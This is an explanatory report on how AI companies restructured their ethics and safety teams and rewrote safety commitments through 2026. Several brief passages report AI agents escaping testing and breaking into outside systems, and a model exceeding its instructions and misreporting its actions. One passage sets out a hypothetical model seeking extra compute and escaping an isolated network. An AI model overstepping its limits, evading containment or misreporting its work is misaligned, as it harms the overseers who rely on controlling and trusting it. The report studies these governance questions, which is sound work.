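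Much less is known about the ethical AI unit at Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. Amazon laid off the unit in March 2023, according to a Financial Times report that Bove summarizes, and did not immediately answer Fortune's questions. The unit's size and duties are unclear, so the case doesn't support any conclusion about how Amazon reviews AI elsewhere.

### Meta's two teams

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up its Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams notice possible harm to society. Its roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, consulted academics, users and outside privacy experts about new features. In 2021 Stewart explained in a post why she was optimistic about this work. A year later Meta disbanded the team (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

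Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, its shares had lost more than half their value that year, and Mark Zuckerberg had told employees that teams would shrink. The company said it was still committed to the team's goals and would reassign most of its members, but it did not guarantee all of them a job. According to Meta, most of the team's members were still at the company in March 2023 and were working directly with product teams.

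Meta formed its Responsible AI team, a separate group, in 2019 to look for problems in its AI, such as training data that was not diverse enough, according to Startup Daily. Meta began to decentralize the team in 2022 and broke it up in November 2023. Most members moved to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. Meta told Reuters (2023) that it wanted them closer to core product development and that they would keep supporting responsible AI across the company.

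Meta's plan to move the specialists is reasonable if they keep enough time and authority to prevent harm. But their managers now want to ship the chatbot, and the specialists may spend most of the week on ordinary development. Meta has not shown how much time they spent on preventing harm after the move.

Less than two years after Meta moved its ethics specialists into generative AI, Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot standards, which allowed romantic conversations with children. Putting specialists next to the product is supposed to catch this kind of fault early.

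### How Google moved its teams

Google has mostly reorganised ethics work rather than closed teams. In 2021 it put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, partly to stabilise them after the dispute over Timnit Gebru. In 2022 it expanded its Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the company's compliance office.

Jen Gennai had founded that team in 2018, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Product teams could ask for a review before launch, and Google counted thousands of these reviews from 2019 onward in *An update on our work in responsible innovation*.

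Google's reviewers could have real influence. The company's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) describes the review of Imagen and Parti, two systems that turn text into pictures. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, violent or pornographic images, and stereotypes, so at first Google stopped even its own employees from generating pictures of people. The employees were disappointed, because other companies' systems allowed it. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could recognize the photorealistic ones. Google used that software to block those faces and allowed other pictures of people.

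Imagen still tended to generate people with lighter skin and to depict professions according to Western gender stereotypes. Google decided not to release it at the time, even though similar systems were available elsewhere.

Google described the team's move to the compliance office as a "milestone moment" in the growing maturity of its governance. A few months later, Google released Bard against the advice of members of that team. The team had gained staff and a place in a company-wide department, but it lacked the authority to stop the release.

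In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the move was meant to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently put other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing.

In early September 2026 Google moved about 90 employees who assessed the risks and social effects of AI from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) says Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after reviewing an internal email. The team tested whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

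Staff feared that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and might not know which questions to ask. They also worried about the independence of their research. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported a concern that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

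Google answered that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". A larger group can share expertise and apply one standard across many products. But if testers do better work close to the people who build the models, as Google reasoned when it made the 2024 move, then moving them to another division would weaken their work. Google's statement did not explain how it would avoid this.

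It is unclear whether the move would make testers less independent. Global affairs has to persuade governments that Google can be trusted with AI, and a bad test result could make that harder. Google's policy staff had already vetted research on sensitive topics in 2020. But DeepMind also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to release its models. In principle, testers who leave DeepMind might find it easier to criticize Gemini. The employees who asked to stay evidently didn't expect that, though some may have preferred to work in a research lab.

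The move may have had little to do with safety in particular. DeepMind was already becoming less separate from Google. Demis Hassabis had just given up running it day to day, and his successor would report to Pichai, who wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work" (Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to California and a lot of people were upset about it. But a general reorganisation can weaken safety testing even if nobody intends it to, because testers depend on colleagues who tell them what is coming.

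The most important question is whether the team keeps its influence over launches. In July 2026 Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said Google would not launch a model without appropriate safeguards if it reached a critical capability level, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). DeepMind also promised in a job advertisement for a chemist that the person's test results would directly influence "Go/No-Go" decisions. If testers still get each new model early and still brief the executives who decide, the new reporting line may not matter much, but three months is too little time to tell.

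### Whether companies cut ethics staff more than others

Twitter fairly clearly cut its ethics team, META, more heavily than the company as a whole. It planned to lay off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees, but kept only one member of META.

Whether Microsoft cut ethics staff more heavily than other staff is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whom one counts. Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team* reports that the company laid off 10,000 people, about 5 percent of its workforce. It closed the whole ethics and society team, which had only about seven members left, but by its own count about 350 people worked on responsible AI at the start of 2023. Seven people are 2 percent of that group. Even if just half of the 350 did this work full-time, the share would be 4 percent, still below the company-wide rate.

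Those figures are favorable to Microsoft, but they leave out the previous October, when about 23 people left the team, most of them transferring elsewhere in the company. If they all stopped working on ethics, the total loss was about 30 people, or roughly 8 percent of the larger group. Other responsible AI staff may also have lost their jobs in the layoffs. The published numbers therefore don't show whether the cut was somewhat lighter or somewhat heavier than the company average.

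Meta cut its workforce by 13 percent in 2022, which would equal about three people on its 24-member Responsible Innovation team. The company said only that "most" members stayed, so anywhere from none to 11 may have left. It gave no figure for the Responsible AI team but said those employees were changing jobs within the company, so the layoff rate may be the wrong comparison.

Google laid off 12,000 people in early 2023. A source familiar with the company told the Financial Times that the layoffs included staff who oversaw ethical AI, and Google said it could not specify the proportion. A Google spokesperson disputed the newspaper's account to Fortune and said the company was still investing in these teams.

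The Financial Times put the number of ethics workers laid off across the industry in the dozens, among tens of thousands of layoffs, according to Information Age. Their small share of total layoffs doesn't show what proportion of ethics staff companies cut. If a company with 100,000 employees, 100 of them in ethics, laid off 10,000 people, including 50 ethics workers, ethics workers would make up only 0.5% of the layoffs, but the company would have lost half of its ethics staff and a tenth of its staff overall. Andrew Strait, a former DeepMind ethics researcher, called it "shocking" how many responsible AI staff companies were letting go when they arguably needed more of them than ever. He had a good point about the timing, since these companies were adding generative AI to their products. Outside Twitter, the figures are not enough to tell whether companies singled out ethics staff.

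Headcounts also don't show how people spend their time. An ethics specialist who moves to a product team might spend the whole week on ethics or none of it, and would count as retained either way. Counting volunteers can overstate how much staff time goes to ethics. In 2022, 423 Google employees advised on the company's AI Principles as a side project, which needed their managers' approval and could take up to a fifth of their working time. That is equivalent to at most 85 full-time staff.

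News coverage probably overstates how badly ethics teams fared, because reporters are less likely to write about a team that keeps all its staff. They covered the end of Microsoft's ethics team in detail, but the main source for the growth of Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2022 is Google's own report.

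## OpenAI's safety and ethics teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's record is easier to follow than Google's or Microsoft's because the company announced its teams by name and said how much computing power one of them would get. Most of the teams worked on safety rather than ethics. OpenAI closed three between May 2024 and February 2026, and in August 2026 it denied a report that it had closed a fourth.

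| Body | Years | Job | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | How to use its own staff and computing budget |
| Preparedness | From October 2023; its present status is disputed | Tests for catastrophic risk, and safeguards against it | What the tests found; others decided on release |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and society were ready for far more capable AI | Advice only |
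| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 | Keeping the company's work and culture in line with its stated mission | Advice only, as far as is publicly known |
| Safety and Security Committee | From May 2024 | Oversight on behalf of the board | Whether a model may be released |

### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. They gave themselves four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI trained its models partly by having people rate their answers, and people can't reliably rate work they don't understand.

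The team simulated this problem with two models in an experiment it published that December. A weak model, roughly at the level of GPT-2, labeled a set of examples, some incorrectly. The researchers then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 outperformed the weak model. When the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident answers, it usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, recovering much but not all of its ability despite the flawed labels.

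Such research needs a lot of computing power, which could otherwise be used to train the next product or serve paying customers. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. Few promises about ethics or safety work have included a specific amount of such an expensive resource.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because the team's share was based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its total every year, the team's 20 units would be a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. OpenAI could also have kept its promise while giving the team very little in the first year and most of its share in the fourth.

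Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to 20 percent, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The report cited about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team. Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could have answered both accounts by publishing the team's chip hours, but did not at the time. By then the question mattered less, because OpenAI had closed the team ten months into a four-year program.

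### Leike's resignation and the exits that followed

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in mid-May 2024. Leike explained on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they "reached a breaking point". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring.

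Leike made the accusation publicly and under his own name, and it fits what other people told Fortune about the chips. But the head of any team that loses a budget fight will probably think the company has its priorities wrong, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. He posted the accusation four days after the launch of GPT-4o, whose tests for catastrophic risk OpenAI had squeezed into a week. Altman did not dispute it in his reply, writing that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

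OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply across its research. Microsoft and Meta have given the same reason for breaking up teams. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took charge of alignment research but left for Anthropic in August, less than three months later. Others had also left by then, including Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who both worked on the experiment with the weak and strong models, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of people at the company working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

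This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on who counts as working on long-term dangers. Still, many of the experts left OpenAI, whereas integration is supposed to keep expertise in the company while moving people to other teams. Some continued their research at Anthropic, which may be good for the field but doesn't help with reviewing OpenAI's models.

### Two advisory teams and two business decisions

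Miles Brundage led OpenAI's team for AGI Readiness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team considered policies to help the company and society prepare for it, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI closed the team and moved its members elsewhere. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, though he did not accuse his employer of bad faith.

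Brundage left OpenAI partly because its rules on publishing had become too restrictive for him. He had helped write several versions of those rules and considered some limits reasonable. His exit was much friendlier than Timnit Gebru's from Google, but the problem was similar, since people who study the risks of AI inside a company need its permission to publish.

In February 2026, OpenAI broke up its small Mission Alignment team after about 17 months and made the team's head, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist". The company called the change a routine reorganisation. Altman had asked Achiam to work across the company so that its parts and its culture served the mission. Gizmodo suggests that the team was the successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment had a different job, which was technical research on controlling models.

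OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which closed in October 2024, was advisory and had no veto. But it could ask whether the company as a whole was prepared for AGI, while the people testing a particular model mostly ask whether that model is safe enough to ship. It is unclear who at OpenAI, if anyone, had assessing the company's overall preparedness as their main job after the team closed.

Two other employees resigned in early 2026 over business decisions rather than dangerous models. The research scientist Zoë Hitzig objected to advertising in ChatGPT, where she said users had created an "archive of human candor". OpenAI said it would label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig feared that advertising would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). A lasting record of unbiased answers would be evidence against her prediction.

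Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She objected mainly to the process, writing that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That may answer concerns about the contract's terms, but it doesn't address how long the company deliberated before signing.

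Tests for dangerous capabilities cannot settle whether a company should run advertising or accept a military contract. A company with excellent safety testing could still need an ethics team for such decisions.

### The head of ethics

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) lists her departure among several prominent exits in a few weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes hers as a senior post that included considering the potential harms and other consequences of more capable AI.

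That description is broad enough to fit much of the company's safety staff. It doesn't show whether Bakalar reviewed products, advised on contracts such as the Pentagon's, or could require any changes. Without that information, Bakalar's title and exit are only weak evidence that OpenAI had ethical review and then lost it. The short stay is more informative, because ethics staff mostly work by persuasion and less than a year is not long to win people over in a company of OpenAI's size.

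### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

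There is a good technical case for integration, because it should allow faults to be fixed earlier. Heidecke's job already included training methods as well as tests. One of those methods was rule-based rewards, in which software scores a model's answers against written rules during training so that the model learns to follow them. Someone who finds a fault during training may be able to fix it before the model is finished. A separate safety team that receives a finished model has fewer options, mostly adding filters, restricting who can use it or recommending a delay.

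The difficulty with the new arrangement is who has the authority to settle disagreements about safety. A safety leader outside research who wants to stop a training run can take the disagreement to the chief executive. Glaese is now responsible for both the progress and the safety of research, so some of these disagreements may end with her. She previously worked on alignment and may well decide them carefully, but fewer people outside her organization will know about them.

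### What is agreed and what is contested about Preparedness

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* without asking OpenAI for comment. A day later, Constantin added the company's denial and conceded that the outlet should have asked.

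| Question | Financial Times report | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, it closed at the end of July | Yes, "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| Who does the work? | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for subjects such as biology and cyberattacks | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
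| Who is in charge? | No single team | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |

The two sides agree on most of the practical points. The work continues, different senior people are responsible for different subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied.

They dispute whether these people still amount to a team, and the disagreement may be partly about wording. OpenAI might call them the Preparedness team because they work on the same subjects and all answer to Jain. An employee might say the team has gone because its members no longer share a manager below Jain, meet or plan their tests together. Knowing whether anyone below Jain is responsible for preparedness as a whole, and who writes the combined assessment before a launch, would mostly settle the question.

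Critics worry that no single team now considers all of a model's risks together, so OpenAI could miss dangers that arise from a combination of traits. For example, the cybersecurity lead might find that a model is very good at breaking into computers but know that it runs on an isolated network. The self-improvement lead might find that the same model sometimes looks for extra computing power to finish its experiments. Each might reasonably judge the risk acceptable, but together the findings mean that the model may try to escape the network and has the skill to do it. The Hugging Face attack, only weeks before the reported change, makes this scenario plausible.

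OpenAI can reasonably reply that Jain sees the results from every subject, and that a cybersecurity specialist working with other cybersecurity researchers will run better tests than a generalist. But Jain also runs the rest of safety systems, and one person reading three reports is a weaker check than a group whose main job is to compare them.

Constantin considers the timing central, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just had its worst known safety failure. But the timing is ambiguous. The Preparedness team was still in its old form while the models were escaping, and a company might reorganise after such a failure because the old arrangement had not prevented it.

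Later events give OpenAI's side some support. The company slowed the release of Astra in August, after the reported closure, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, when Jain explained why. So safety staff could still contribute to a delay after the reorganisation. Neither case is much evidence about combined risks, however. The August slowdown concerned only hacking and may have relied on work begun under the old structure, while GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done.

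### The board's committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Superalignment ended. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he would help oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. By September 2026, the committee had the final say on whether OpenAI released a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch.

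That is more formal power than any of OpenAI's staff teams had, but it is much harder to tell how the committee uses it. OpenAI has not identified a release that the committee refused, and its part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is unclear. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's response to them.

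A veto over releases could not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. To prevent a repeat, the committee would need a say in training and internal use as well.

The committee would also need good information. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) points out that agents had broken into outside systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing, and part-time board members were unlikely to find out first. Helen Toner, who was on the board in 2023, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner and three colleagues, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days, even though the board had a clear legal right to remove him. A refusal to release one model would probably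 meet less resistance, but a committee that blocked an important product would still need the staff to accept its decision.

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the committee. He had helped develop the method of training models on human ratings while at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later founded a research center on alignment. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that rapid progress could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was mainly concerned about AI that automates AI research, because better AI researchers would build still better ones and people might not keep up. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate its research within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take anywhere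 from several months to several years.

A company that only wanted a friendly committee would have been unlikely to choose Christiano. Critics might answer that a respected skeptic helps a company's reputation more than a friend does. Christiano seems to have anticipated this criticism, writing that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices and that people should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

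### A resignation and three dismissals

David Robinson, who quit OpenAI in the fall of 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He explained his exit in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He objected to the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), because rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices, and thought that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

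If Robinson is right, the argument over who reports to whom matters less than it seems, since neither a separate team nor an integrated one can be careful at that speed. He wanted AI labs to work more like airlines and nuclear plants, with several layers of safeguards so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. The comparison fits the Hugging Face attack, which ordinary precautions could have prevented, better than it fits alignment. Engineers know what it means for a reactor to stay cool, but Robinson himself argued that the industry has not defined alignment. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

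At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups on October 8. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

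Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

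As with Margaret Mitchell's dismissal from Google, outsiders can't decide who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company may have good reasons to limit what its employees tell even an evaluator it has invited, particularly about security flaws it hasn't yet fixed. But the effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. If staff don't know which message to METR was unacceptable, the safest course is to tell METR less. The three researchers feared this, and it would weaken outside evaluation just as OpenAI and its competitors were promising more of it.

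OpenAI could reassure its staff without publishing the messages. It could let METR and the Safety and Security Committee read them, and tell employees what they may share with an evaluator without asking permission.

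## Whether companies kept their written commitments

A company can move or dismiss its ethics staff without telling anyone, but it can't easily hide a change to a published promise. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all rewritten important promises since 2018. The old versions are still available, so outsiders can compare the wording with what each company did.

| Promise | First version | Later version | What the company did |
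|---|---|---|---|
| Google on weapons and surveillance | A list of uses it would not pursue (2018) | No list (2025) | Left one Pentagon project, then took on other military work |
| Anthropic on pausing | Pause whenever safeguards fall behind (2023) | Delay only in certain competitive situations (2026) | Paused some training and delayed a later model |
| Anthropic on military use | No autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Same limits | Refused the Pentagon's terms |
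| OpenAI on "critical" models | No further development (2023) | A halt until it has specified adequate safeguards (2025) | Paused part of its training for two weeks |

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but emails obtained by the Intercept showed that the company expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. On June 1 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract, and six days later Pichai published the company's AI principles.

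The principles included a list of four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Pichai added that Google would still work with the military on such things as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

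Google's AI principles seem to have had some effect at first. In October 2018 the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have withdrawn because of the principles alone.

The words "principal purpose" were loose enough for Google to argue that two government cloud contracts did not break its commitment, since a general cloud service has many purposes. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, over the objections of some of their employees. The following year Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

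In February 2025 Google removed the whole list. It now promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. To explain the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security. They added that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

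These are reasons for doing more military work, but they don't explain why Google had to drop its weapons pledge, since it had already allowed itself a good deal of military work in 2018. Hassabis and Manyika also didn't describe a useful project that the pledge had wrongly blocked. Five months after Google dropped the pledge, the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

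### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic made a more precise promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the big labs' safety frameworks (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell short of what the policy required. The policy, modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

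Anthropic also planned to test models often enough to stop training before they became dangerous. It would test a model every three months and each time its "effective compute", a measure of computing power adjusted for better training methods, grew fourfold. The tests had to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. Suppose that level is 600 units, so the warning comes at 100. A model that just passes at 99 units is tested again by 396, which still leaves time to stop. If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training while it investigated.

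Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would consult governments first. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

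Anthropic's own review of the first year found fairly small lapses. The company reported that one round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It then doubled the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. That reason is plausible, but the change also made the rule easier to keep.

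The first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model needed ASL-3 safeguards. It introduced them, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. The policy therefore changed a product before release, as intended. But the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and it may have been, but it came just as the standard was about to become burdensome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained about changes like this when he wrote that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

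In 2023 Anthropic also committed to defining ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, a promise it later dropped. In February 2026, nine months after activating the ASL-3 safeguards, it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined". It had rewritten the policy in the meantime, so it may never have broken the version in force, but anyone who relied on the 2023 text would have expected ASL-4 to be defined by then.

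### The February 2026 rewrite

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

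Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as its main reason that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor, an executive made the same argument to TIME, asking in effect why a company should bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead".

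Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a blog post. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards it was considering for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

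Under the new version, Anthropic must still delay a model in two situations:

- It is developing a model that could dramatically speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then needs a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it has a significant lead.
- All its competitors at that level can make such an argument. Anthropic must then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

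Neither rule applies if a careless rival is close behind, so the promise is weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. This pattern closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

Anthropic also added some obligations. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and say so when it thinks those risks are high in absolute terms. If its case for continuing depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

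In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet. It is a loss for anyone who wanted a rule that Anthropic had to follow even if that meant falling behind. But the company announced the change openly, before the old rule had forced a pause, and later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

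Anthropic used that freedom within months. In mid-August 2026, according to Axios, it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. By September 2, it had revealed that it had temporarily paused some advanced training, amid concern about AI agents attacking outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

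A harder case followed in November, when Anthropic met one of the policy's most serious thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up. On November 10, it told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the prospectus refers to a trend rather than a single model.

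Acting on a forecast is sensible here because evidence of faster progress appears only after the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. Using the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it probably had not.

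However, outsiders can't check the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

The consequences are milder than they would have been under the old policy, which required adequate safeguards before Anthropic trained or deployed such a model. Under the February version, Anthropic instead plans to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research, examine its models' alignment systematically, and submit its risk reports to outside review.

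Anthropic has already completed at least one goal on the list. On October 6, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to match or beat all the outsiders who take part in its bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had published the target and the date in advance, which most companies don't do.

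In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the original prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. A month later, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. So for now, Anthropic has been more cautious than its new written commitments require. But outsiders can't predict when it will be again, because the decision depends on its leaders' judgment.

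### Anthropic's refusal to drop its military limits

The week Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, it was holding to another promise despite pressure from the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government would not accept any restrictions. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was threatening the company's $200 million contract.

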